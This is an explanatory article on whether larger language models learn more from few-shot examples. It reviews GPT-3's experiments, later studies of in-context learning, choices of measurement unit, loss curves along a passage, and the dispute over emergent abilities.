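# Do larger language models learn more from fewer examples, and would that make their learning human-like?

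## What are few-shot learning and sample efficiency?

Few-shot learning means learning to do a task from a handful of worked examples. Sample efficiency measures how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task. Both ideas are older than today's chatbots, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) brought them much wider attention. It presented GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, which could take up many tasks from a few examples in its input. Larger versions of GPT-3 generally did this better than smaller ones, but this doesn't show that they learned faster, because they may have had less left to learn.

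### Tokens, parameters and training

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word may be a single token and a rare word several. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, it picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

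The probabilities are computed by a neural network, which has many layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Those strengths, along with some other adjustable numbers, are the model's parameters, and a "larger" model has more of them. GPT-3 has 175 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion, and Kimi (2026) lists 2.8 trillion for its K3 model. Recent counts can mislead, since DeepSeek's model uses only 49 billion of its parameters on any one token.

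Training sets the model's parameters. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text. A penalty called the loss is small when the model gave the true token a high probability and large when it did not. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have lowered the loss. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens in pretraining, and DeepSeek's largest V4 model processed 33 trillion, about 110 times as many.

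Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, which changes the model's parameters again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a general-purpose model that developers train further on radiological images. When GPT-3 appeared, fine-tuning a model for one language task typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and Brown and colleagues wanted a model that didn't need them.

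Once training is over, people use the model by giving it a prompt, the text it processes before it produces any of its own.

### What changes when a model processes a prompt

A few-shot prompt is a prompt with worked examples in it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, use one that is about as short as they come:

```
hello -> bonjour
thank you -> merci
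goodbye ->
```

A capable model will continue this prompt with "au revoir", even though nothing in it mentions French or translation. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers. Each layer combines them with its parameters, and a component called attention uses the numbers at earlier positions to update those at later ones. These intermediate results are the model's activations. The activations at the last arrow therefore depend on the two pairs above, which makes a French farewell far more probable than it would be without them.

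The activations are specific to that prompt, and processing it doesn't change the parameters. If someone then enters only the last line in a new session, the two examples have no effect on the answer.

Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning improvement that comes from material in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) analysed the standard building block of these models, in which an attention layer feeds a second layer of ordinary network units. They showed that running the block with examples in the prompt is mathematically equivalent to running it without them after a small adjustment to the second layer's parameters. The model doesn't store this adjustment, which lasts only as long as the prompt. The result means that fixed parameters do not rule out meaningful learning, but it doesn't establish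 how much learning a particular prompt produces.

Each setting is named for the number of examples the model is given. Zero-shot means an instruction with no examples, and one-shot means a single example. For GPT-3, few-shot meant as many examples as would fit in the context window, the longest input the model can process. That window held 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens, so the number of examples now depends more on the user's choice than on the size of the window.

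Brown and colleagues point out that a zero-shot test of what a model can already do may leave the task unclear. Even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may not know which columns to include. One example would settle that without teaching them anything about sprinting. Some of the benefit of examples comes from clarifying the task in this way.

### Two loops of learning

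Brown and colleagues describe the process as one loop inside another. The outer loop is pretraining, which slowly changes the model's parameters. The inner loop runs within a single prompt, takes seconds, and works through activations alone.

Training, the outer loop, produces in-context learning, the inner loop, although nobody programs it in. Ordinary text is full of passages that repeat a pattern, such as a glossary, a list of countries and capitals, or a page of sums. The tenth line of a glossary is easier to predict for a model that uses the first nine, so training that lowers the loss favours parameters that make use of earlier lines. Lampinen and colleagues suggest more broadly that any body of text in which earlier material helps to predict later material will train some form of in-context learning. One of their examples is a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase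 because "it" is too big, where only the rest of the sentence settles what "it" refers to. They also count following an instruction and playing a role. On this view few-shot prompting is a small part of a wide range of in-context learning, and a model may benefit from a prompt without inferring any rule from the examples in it.

Fine-tuning counts as part of the outer loop even when the dataset is tiny, because it changes the parameters. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, a mathematical account from 2026, likewise distinguishes in-context learning, which leaves the parameters fixed, from continual learning, which updates them on a series of new datasets.

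### Counting the examples

Let S(n) be a learner's score on some task after n examples. Its sample efficiency at a target score p is then

n(p) = the smallest n for which S(n) ≥ p.

A lower n(p) means a more efficient learner. The plot of S(n) against n is the learning curve, and its left end, S(0), is the starting score.

A measure of sample efficiency is only meaningful alongside the task, the target score and what the learner knew beforehand. Changing the target alone can change how two models compare. Suppose model A scores 50% on a task with no examples, 70% after four and 90% after 32. Model B starts at 70% and also needs 32 examples to reach 90%. If the target is 70%, B looks far more efficient because it needs no examples while A needs four, but if the target is 90%, they tie. B's zero at the lower target doesn't show that it learns quickly, because it scored 70% before seeing any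 examples.

Brown and colleagues drew the examples at random for each test question and found that more examples were usually but not always better. A learning curve can therefore dip. A value of n(p) from one lucky draw may also not repeat on the next, so averaging over many draws is safer.

Prior knowledge is the hardest condition to specify, and an experiment with a video game shows how much it affects measured sample efficiency. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, asked forty people to finish a small platform game without instructions. They needed about 3,000 key presses. Forty others needed about 6,500 to finish a version with the same layout and rules but new artwork, in which ladders no longer looked like ladders and enemies no longer looked dangerous. A program that learned by trial and error, starting with no knowledge of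 the world, took about 4 million inputs on either version. People were therefore about 1,300 times as efficient as the program on the first version and about 600 times on the second, although neither the program nor human learning ability had changed.

Dubey and colleagues then used a larger game, with 120 players per version, and disguised every visual cue about objects at once. The average time to finish rose from 1.8 minutes to 20 minutes. Players of the disguised version still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a figure left, so the experiment didn't test people without prior knowledge, and probably no experiment on adults could.

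The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill over some range of tasks. To compare two systems fairly, one would start them from similar knowledge, give them similar amounts of practice on tasks not known in advance, and see which becomes more skilled. Without such controls, a developer can get a high score on any task by supplying enough knowledge or practice beforehand.

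Language models meet at best half of that condition. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. This equal experience makes the GPT-3 family a cleaner comparison than most newer models offer, because recent gains, according to Bengio and colleagues, have come increasingly from later training stages and from extra computation at the time of use. But equal experience does not give equal knowledge, because a larger model can retain more of the same text. It may therefore start a "new" task with more relevant knowledge than a smaller model has.

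### Total and marginal data needs

People who disagree about whether language models are wasteful with data are often counting different things. A model's total data need is everything it has processed since training began. Its marginal data need is the extra data it takes to add one more skill. GPT-3 looks very inefficient by the first measure and fairly efficient by the second. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion English words, which Brown and colleagues list as a weakness because it is far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. The few-shot examples for a new task, however, had to fit into 2,048 tokens.

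The same split applies to people. An adult who picks up a card game in ten minutes has a tiny marginal need, and nobody adds in the decades spent learning to count, take turns and follow rules. A fair comparison sets total against total or marginal against marginal. It is easy to slip into setting a machine's pretraining beside a person's ten minutes. (What belongs in the human total, given that people also see and hear, is a contested matter of its own.)

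The two quantities are connected. If a model is pretrained on D tokens and then used for k different tasks, each of which needs m more tokens of examples, it uses an average of D/k + m tokens per task. Even spread over a million tasks, GPT-3's pretraining comes to 300,000 tokens per task, far more than any prompt it could accept. The average falls as k grows, even if m stays the same, so a model can use fewer tokens per task by serving more tasks, without getting any better at learning the next one.

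The number of additional examples a model needs to learn a skill also differs between prompting and fine-tuning. Examples that suffice in a prompt may be too few, or more than enough, to produce the same skill through fine-tuning, so a figure for one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

### Two readings of the same success

Suppose two people are told that CAT becomes DBU and SUN becomes TVO, and are asked what DOG becomes. Both correctly answer EPH. The first has never seen such a puzzle and works out from the examples that each letter moves one place along the alphabet. This is task learning. The second has solved dozens of these puzzles and uses the examples only to identify which familiar rule applies, which is task recognition. Each person needed two examples, so n(p) is the same for both.

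The same two explanations could account for larger models' success with few examples. Larger models may be better at task learning, meaning they need fewer examples than smaller models to learn something new. Or they may have wider task coverage, meaning pretraining has already made them able, or nearly able, to do more tasks, and the examples only indicate which one to do.

Average scores cannot separate learning new tasks from fewer examples from already covering more tasks. Suppose a test contains ten tasks, and any model needs two examples for a task it already covers and 200 for one it does not. A small model that covers three tasks needs about 141 examples per task on average, while a large model that covers eight needs about 42. The large model appears more than three times as sample-efficient, although both models need 200 examples for a task that neither covers.

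Brown and colleagues left the question open and chose terms that don't assume an answer. They describe a spectrum from tasks a model has seen in the same form during pretraining, through familiar tasks in an unfamiliar format, to skills learned entirely from the prompt. They argue that the ability to translate must come from pretraining, since no one could learn French from a dozen word pairs. They thought that unscrambling words, or using an invented word after one definition, was more likely to be learned from the prompt. The explanations are also compatible, since a larger model could have both advantages, in different proportions on different tasks.

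The two explanations make different predictions only when the task is new to every model being compared. On such a task, larger models should keep their advantage if they are better at task learning, but lose it if the advantage comes entirely from wider coverage. Such a task is hard to find because the models have processed much of what people have ever put online.

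## Does few-shot performance rise with model size?

Larger models usually score higher than smaller ones on few-shot tests, but they do not always gain more from the examples. A model's few-shot gain is its score with n examples minus its score with none, S(n) − S(0). The claim that larger models gain more comes from the GPT-3 experiments of 2020, where the gain tended to grow with the number of parameters. Later results are mixed. In several tests from 2025 and 2026, the larger model gained less than the smaller one, and in some it did worse with examples than without.

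### The GPT-3 experiments

Brown and colleagues gave all eight sizes of GPT-3 the same tests in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings. The gap between the three settings often grew with model size, which they described as "perhaps suggesting that larger models are more proficient meta-learners", meaning better at picking up tasks from a prompt.

In one puzzle that the team invented, the model had to recover a common word after a random punctuation mark or space was put between its letters, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". With 100 examples in the prompt, the 125-million-parameter model solved 0.1% of these puzzles, the 13-billion-parameter model 27.3% and the 175-billion-parameter model 67.2%. The largest model solved only 8.3% with no examples and 45.4% with one, so most of its final score depended on the examples. Accuracy rose more steeply with the number of examples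 in larger models, whether or not the prompt described the task. But size did not help with every puzzle of this kind, and even the largest model solved less than 1% when the words were spelled backwards.

Brown and colleagues also averaged the 42 benchmarks that they scored by accuracy. The zero-shot average rose steadily with model size, and the few-shot average rose faster. Their caption says this demonstrates that larger models are better at in-context learning, while their main text qualifies the claim with "perhaps". They also warn against treating the average as "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". It gives a percentage point the same weight on every benchmark, even though guessing earns 50% on two-way choices and almost nothing on open trivia questions.

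### Gains that vary from task to task

The benefit of examples varied widely across the tasks behind that average. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the largest model scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, it scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. Its score on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, nearly tripled, from 14.4% without examples to 41.5% with them. On the original Winograd test, where the model works out what a pronoun refers to, examples made almost no difference, with scores of 88.3% without them and 88.6% with several.

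ANLI was hard for models of every size. Each item has two statements, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would get about 33% of items right. The seven smaller models scored close to that even with 50 examples, and the largest reached 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the test's three rounds.

The gain from few-shot examples did not always rise with model size. On TriviaQA, it grew from 2.8 points at 125 million parameters to 15.7 at 13 billion, then fell to 6.9 at 175 billion. The largest model already answered 64.3% of the questions correctly without examples, compared with 41.8% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so it had less room to improve.

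Results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fit the claim much better. Examples that presented the task as filling in a blank cut the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% and raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%. But a single example lowered the largest model's accuracy to 72.5%. Brown and colleagues suggest that models need several examples to recognise the pattern.

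### The flat-curve objection

SuperGLUE is a standard set of eight language tasks, such as answering yes/no questions and judging whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues used it for their most detailed study of how the number of examples affects performance. The table gives each model's average scores and two columns of differences calculated from them.

| Parameters | No examples | 1 example | 32 examples | Gain from the first | Gain from the next 31 |
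|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 | +13.8 | −4.2 |
| 350 million | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 | +7.7 | +1.1 |
| 760 million | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 | +9.9 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 | +8.2 | +2.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 | +11.1 | +3.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 | +7.4 | +3.9 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 | +9.9 | +2.6 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | +10.7 | +4.3 |

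Within days of the paper's release, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) objected in *GPT-3* that one example did better than none, but after that the plot was "a pretty flat line", with little sign that the model kept learning as it went through the prompt. The largest model's results support this. The first example raised its score by 10.7 points, and the next 31 together added only 4.3.

Even the gain from the first example overstates what the models learned. One of the eight tasks is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing would score 50%. Without examples, all eight models scored 0% on it, which suggests their answers were in the wrong form. With one example they scored about 50%, no better than chance. That change alone adds about 6 points to an eight-task average, more than half of the largest model's gain from its first example.

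But the table also gives some support to the original claim. The gain from the first example shows no clear trend with size, but the change from the next 31 tends to rise with size, from −4.2 points for the smallest model to +4.3 for the largest, though it is small for every model. It is unclear how strong this evidence is, because the plot has no error bars, as nostalgebraist complained, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the 2.7-billion one with both one example and 32.

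nostalgebraist had at first overlooked the plot for the symbol puzzle, and on finding it called it more impressive than the SuperGLUE one, though of little significance for language understanding in general. In a later review of the post, the blogger stood by most of the criticism but withdrew the jibe that this was about the least interesting paper one could imagine on such models.

### Later measurements

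Other researchers soon reported similar size effects for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) cites a claim published in 2022 that examples with written-out reasoning helped only at about 100 billion parameters and hurt most models with fewer than 10 billion.

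Examples helped small models only a little. In *Small Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters and tested a selection on eight tasks. Five examples improved scores by 2.1% on average. Google's Gemma 2 gained most, at 4.8%, while LaMini lost more than 2%. Nearly all the models benefited on difficult science questions, but hardly any did on two easier tests of common sense. Larger models tended to gain more, consistent with the GPT-3 result.

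Two more recent studies also suggest that larger models gain more from examples, with qualifications. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests models that take both images and text, with no examples and with 16. In most model families, the larger models gained more from the examples, though not on every task. *GRAD* (2025) describes a system that writes new examples for each question. The 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gained significantly from these examples on some datasets, while smaller models did better without examples on other datasets. Those other datasets were also less like the example generator's training material, so model size may not explain the whole difference.

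The trend is harder to find in instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in following written requests. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 of these models multiple-choice questions, with and without three examples, and measured how often their answers used a permitted label, such as B or II, whether or not the answer was right. Within the Qwen family, the examples raised this rate for the models with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters, but not for those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion.

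Accuracy did not rise steadily with size either. Questions with numbered options give the clearest comparison, because all seven Qwen models gave a permitted number at least 98% of the time even without examples. On those questions, examples added 5.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 9.7 for the 3-billion one, but less than one point for any model with 7 billion or more. Lim and Lim used compressed versions of all the models and tested the largest on only 5% of the questions, so small differences between sizes may not be real.

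Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, found that larger models in the next Qwen generation gained less from examples when sorting Ukrainian news articles into seven topics. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters gained 37.3, 35.0 and 14.7 points. With examples, all three scored about the same, at 73.0%, 75.0% and 72.5%. The largest gained least because it started at 57.8%, while the smallest started at 35.8%. When the models classified the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases, the changes were +9.7, −0.5 and +1.5 points. Each test had only about 200 items, so the last two changes are hard to distinguish from zero.

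Dwivedi and Soni (2026) found an even sharper contrast on English news in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* They tested five models with up to eight examples, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to each of four news categories. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 0.53 without examples to 0.87 with two, then fell to 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, had the best score of the five without examples, at 0.91, but fell to 0.64 with two.

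Dwivedi and Soni had to rule out a scoring error as the cause of that fall. Their first scoring program often missed the category when the 70-billion-parameter model gave it inside a longer answer. The fall remained after they fixed the program, but the choice of examples may partly explain it. Two examples can illustrate at most two of the four categories, and the study used fixed sets of examples, whereas Brown and colleagues mostly drew new ones for each question.

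In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically raised the text classification scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 1–3%, such as from 86.7 to 88.1 on one news test. They often raised the scores of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 by more than 10%, but these gains were not reliable, and its score fell by about 4% on one set of questions.

No simple rule about size fits all these results. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports opposite patterns in two model families. With correct examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained 26.2 points and the 72-billion version only 10.6, but Llama 3.1 lost 8.0 points at 8 billion parameters and gained 14.0 at 70 billion. Starting scores explain part of the disagreement, since a model that already gets 90% right cannot gain 20 points, but they do not explain why a strong model would lose accuracy.

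### Examples and reasoning models

Examples in the prompt lower accuracy especially often in tests of reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports tests of five such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. Including worked solutions in the prompt lowered every model's accuracy on both tests, and adding more solutions lowered it further. Two of the models had trained on solutions in the same style as those in the prompt, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their losses.

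*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports a milder version of the same result for recent strong models. With eight examples, chosen by various methods for their relevance to the question, accuracy was mostly no higher than the zero-shot score. The paper argues that these models no longer pick up any reasoning from the examples, which now mainly show the format of the answer.

Some of the harm may come from the length of the prompt. In one experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5% when examples retrieved from a pool of hard problems replaced randomly chosen ones. The retrieved examples were much longer, and accuracy returned to about 68% when fewer of them were used to match the original prompt's length. Since adding examples lengthens the prompt, a drop in accuracy as examples are added may reflect the extra length more than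 the examples' content.

Ovcharov examined one model more closely, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Its accuracy on Ukrainian news fell from 58.3% to 55.9% with examples in the prompt. When Ovcharov blocked the model's attention to the examples at the point where it chose its answer, without shortening the prompt, accuracy rose to 59.3%. That suggests that the content of the examples, and not just the added length, was lowering accuracy, although the recovery amounts to about seven of 204 articles.

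We can infer little from these results about how well a reasoning model would learn something new. A model that already has a method for solving a competition problem gains little from three more worked solutions, and they can make its answers worse. The same model might benefit a lot from examples of an unfamiliar rule.

### Why a newer model is not just a larger one

Comparisons between successive commercial models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-5.2, don't reliably show how size affects the few-shot gain. The data, the post-training (everything developers do after pretraining) and the amount of reasoning before an answer usually change between generations too, and each can alter that gain.

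Training data can affect performance more than model size does. In the survey by Lu and colleagues, a 2024 model called DCLM-1B averaged 57.7% on tests of common sense and problem solving, while Pythia-2.8B, from 2023, averaged 44.8% with twice as many parameters. DCLM-1B had processed about 14 times as much text, and its developers had filtered that text for quality. Training data can also vary within a model family. Alibaba trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 on 12 trillion tokens and the 1.5-billion version on 7 trillion.

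Developers also train some small models to imitate the predictions of larger ones, a method called distillation. Lu and colleagues list Gemma 2 as one such model, and it gained the most from examples in their tests. If a small model got some of its ability from a large one, comparing the two will understate the effect of size.

Post-training directly affects the starting score. A model trained to follow thousands of kinds of instructions may give answers in the right form without any examples. Its few-shot gain then shrinks, even if it learns from examples as well as it did before.

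*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tests small models fine-tuned to find relationships between people, places and things in a text. The larger SmolLM model did much better than the smaller one, but it also belonged to a later generation, so the effects of size and generation are hard to separate. The two sizes of Qwen2.5 came from the same generation, and the difference between them was small.

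The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers can vary between two tests of the same model, which makes it the easiest of these factors to overlook. Ovcharov switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, and Dwivedi and Soni limited every answer to 20 tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. A model that can reason first might infer from the instruction alone what it would otherwise need an example to learn. Few-shot gains measured under such limits may therefore not carry over to the way people now use these models.

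To isolate the effect of model size, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same text, give them the same post-training, and test them with the same prompts and the same limit on reasoning. Few companies have a commercial reason to do this, so the GPT-3 experiments of 2020 are still among the best evidence.

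## Do larger models gain more from each example, or only start higher?

Larger models usually have higher learning curves because they start with higher scores, but a higher curve isn't necessarily steeper. Whether theirs is steeper depends partly on the unit used to measure gains. Most few-shot tests use percentage points, and other units can change which of two models gains more. Loss on ordinary text and comparisons with an ideal learner are finer measures. On both, larger models get more out of a prompt, though some of that advantage may come from what they already know.

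### Four measures of one gain

Suppose a small model's score on a task rises from 40% with no examples to 60% with eight, while a large model's rises from 60% to 75%. Which model gained more from the examples?

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 20 | 15 | Small |
| Log-odds gained | 0.81 | 0.69 | Small |
| Share of errors removed | 33.3% | 37.5% | Large |
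| Examples needed to reach 60% | 8 | 0 | Large |

Percentage points are the natural unit for deciding whether to use examples at all, since they give the number of extra questions per hundred that the model will get right.

Log-odds fit the idea that each example is a piece of evidence. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so they add to the log-odds. Eight examples multiply the small model's odds by 2.25, from 2:3 to 3:2, and double the large model's odds, from 3:2 to 3:1. Log-odds also allow for the greater difficulty of improving a high score. A shift in log-odds that takes one model from 50% to 73% would take another only from 90% to 96%.

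The share of errors removed matters most to someone who has to find and correct the mistakes. The small model's errors fall from 60 in a hundred to 40, a reduction of about 33%, and the large model's fall from 40 to 25, a reduction of about 38%.

At a target of 60%, the difference in sample efficiency reflects only the large model's head start. It would be more useful to know how many more examples the small model needs to get from 60% to 75%, which the table doesn't show. If it needs eight, the two models have the same learning curve and the large one is eight examples further along it. If it needs 30, the large model improves faster from the same level. This test slightly disadvantages the small model, because it already has eight examples in its prompt and the next ones may be repetitive.

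The choice of unit doesn't always change which model gains more. On TriviaQA, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 gained more percentage points than the 175-billion-parameter one, gained more log-odds (0.63 against 0.32), and removed a larger share of its errors (27% against 19%).

### Ceilings and floors

Near the top of the scale, accuracy can rise by only a few percentage points, while log-odds and the share of errors removed make small changes look large. Going from 98% to 99% on a 200-question test means two more right answers, but it removes half the errors and adds 0.70 log-odds, slightly more than the large model gained in the example.

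The ceiling may also be lower than 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. If the key were wrong on a tenth of the questions, a perfect model would score about 90%. With that ceiling, the small model in the example removed 40% of its avoidable errors and the large one 50%, a wider gap than first appeared.

Guessing creates a floor. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. A standard correction estimates the share of questions that a model really knows as

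k = (S − g) / (1 − g),

where S is the score and g is the score from guessing. If the example used four-option questions, the small model would go from knowing 20% of the answers to knowing 47%, and the large one from 47% to 67%. The gains in log-odds become 1.25 and 0.83, so the small model's lead on that measure more than triples. The shares of errors removed stay the same, because the correction divides every error rate by the same number.

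These distortions matter most when one model scores near the floor and the other near the ceiling, which is common when the models differ a hundredfold in size. A claim that one of them gains more is safest when it holds in several units of measurement and both models score near the middle of the range.

### Fitting the start and the slope separately

Another approach is to fit an equation to the whole learning curve, with separate terms for the start and the slope. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived one from the assumption that a model behaves like a Bayesian learner. Such a learner begins with a probability for each task it might be facing, then adjusts those probabilities according to how well each task accounts for the examples. With only two candidate tasks, their equation implies that after n examples

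log-odds of the right task = log-odds before any examples + K × n × log(P⁺/P⁻).

P⁺ is the probability of a typical example under the right task, and P⁻ is its probability under the wrong one. The first term on the right is the starting point. K, which controls the slope, is a fitted number for how much the model extracts from each example.

Measuring how many examples a model needs to reach a single target can hide whether it starts higher or gains more from each example. Suppose each example is four times as likely under the right task. A model with starting odds of 1:100 and a K of 1 needs four examples before the right task becomes more likely than not. So does a model with starting odds of 1:10 and a K of 0.5. Their full curves would still differ, because each further example multiplies the first model's odds by four and the second's by two.

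Arora and colleagues fitted the equation to small models they had trained on artificial text from five random sources. The models had up to 16 layers and 114 million parameters. All received about the same amount of training computation, so the larger ones made fewer passes over the data. Longer examples raised K, particularly in the larger models. This suggests that size can affect how much a model gains from each example as well as where it starts, at least when the examples carry enough information. But all five sources had appeared in training, so a higher K meant faster identification of a familiar source. Curves derived without any Bayesian assumption fitted the results about as well, and the team did not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

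### Loss along a passage of text

A model's loss on ordinary text gives a learning curve without a separate test. The model has one earlier token to use when it predicts the second token of a passage, and 499 by the time it predicts the 500th. Averaging the loss at each position over thousands of passages shows how much the model benefits from additional context.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how loss changes with a token's position in passages of 1,024 tokens. Loss fell as a power law in position, steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The exponent was larger for larger models, so their loss fell faster. Loss also improved steadily with model size at every position except the first, where there is no context to use. Kaplan and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models can detect patterns from less context.

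Two years later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), from a team at Anthropic, reported what looks like the opposite. It defined an in-context learning score as the difference between a model's loss at the 50th token and its loss at the 500th. After an early stage of training, the score was about 0.4 nats almost regardless of size, from tiny two-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. A fall of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the true token about 1.5 times as much probability.) The score also stayed about the same as training went on, although the models' predictions kept improving.

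Positions 50 and 500 were arbitrary choices, so the team also compared various positions with the last one in the context, the 8,192nd. The differences between models remained small, and for some positions the small models did slightly more in-context learning than the large ones.

The two findings are compatible, mainly because they cover different parts of a passage. Olsson and colleagues found that large models predict better throughout the passage, but gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, models of all sizes improve by roughly the same amount. A score that starts at the 50th token leaves out the early tokens, where size makes the most difference.

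Two invented curves show how this can happen. Suppose the small model's loss at position T is 4 + 3.6 × T^(−0.5) and the large model's is 2.6 + 5 × T^(−0.6). The large model's exponent is larger in magnitude, as in the 2020 results.

| Position | Small model's loss | Large model's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.60 | 7.60 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.14 | 3.86 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 4.51 | 3.08 | 1.43 |
| 500 | 4.16 | 2.72 | 1.44 |
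| Fall from 50 to 500 | 0.35 | 0.36 | |

Almost nine-tenths of the final gap is there by the tenth token, and the in-context learning scores are nearly identical.

The comparison again depends on the unit. Between positions 50 and 500, the two models' losses fall by about the same number of nats, but that is about 8% of the small model's loss and about 12% of the large model's, because the large model starts with a lower loss. Olsson and colleagues say the last few tenths of a nat are probably harder to remove than the first, so an equal fall may be a greater achievement for a large model. They could not explain why the added difficulty would so closely cancel the added ability.

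Later work on longer passages also found larger powers in larger models. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to contexts of up to 32,768 tokens. They fitted the loss with a power law plus a constant. For the largest model, each doubling of the context cut the part of the loss above the constant by about 30%. They concluded that larger models use context more effectively. The power alone doesn't establish this, because it describes how quickly that part of the loss shrinks, not how large it is. In the invented example, the model with the larger power gained almost nothing extra between positions 50 and 500. The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, since the two smaller models trained on sequences twice as long as the two larger ones did.

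Part of the slope comes from the text itself, because a story becomes easier for any reader to predict once the characters have names and the plot is under way. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trained three kinds of network on growing amounts of simple stories. As the training data increased, the early part of the loss curve settled towards a power law with an exponent of about 0.33 for all three. On Wikipedia articles the exponent was about 0.27. A text's regularities limit how much any model can gain from context. This limit might help explain why models of different sizes improve by similar amounts later in a passage, but these experiments varied the training data, not the model size.

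The steep early fall in large models' loss is also only weak evidence that they learn faster, because prior knowledge often has no effect on the loss until the context calls for it, and then it looks like a gain from context. For example, after the words "The capital of Burkina Faso is", a model that learned this fact in training can predict "Ouagadougou" with confidence, while a model that didn't gains little from the same words. Neither model had an advantage on the first token or learned any geography from the sentence. Olsson and colleagues suggest that greater knowledge of the world may be part of the reason large models do so well after only a few tokens.

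The length of the training context and the type of network also affect how well a model predicts tokens at different positions. Kaplan and colleagues found that even modestly sized models trained on eight-token contexts could beat their largest long-context models on the earliest tokens, since the short-context models could use all their capacity for those positions. LSTMs, an older type of network, matched transformers (the type behind most current language models) on early tokens but fell well behind on later ones.

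### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The way a test is scored can also make large models appear to gain more. This is one side of a dispute over "emergent" abilities, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called a few-shot ability emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and then do much better. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps may come from the metric, because all-or-nothing scores can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

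Suppose a test gives credit only if all ten tokens of an answer are right, and a model gets each token right independently with probability q. Its score is then q¹⁰. If examples in the prompt raise q from 50% to 60% for a small model, its score rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. If they raise q from 85% to 95% for a large model, its score rises from 20% to 60%. The large model gains about 40 points on the test and the small one about half a point, even though the examples improved their accuracy per token equally.

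A pass mark has the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a benchmark that records only whether a hidden score is above a threshold. The score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale, but the recorded ability jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the threshold.

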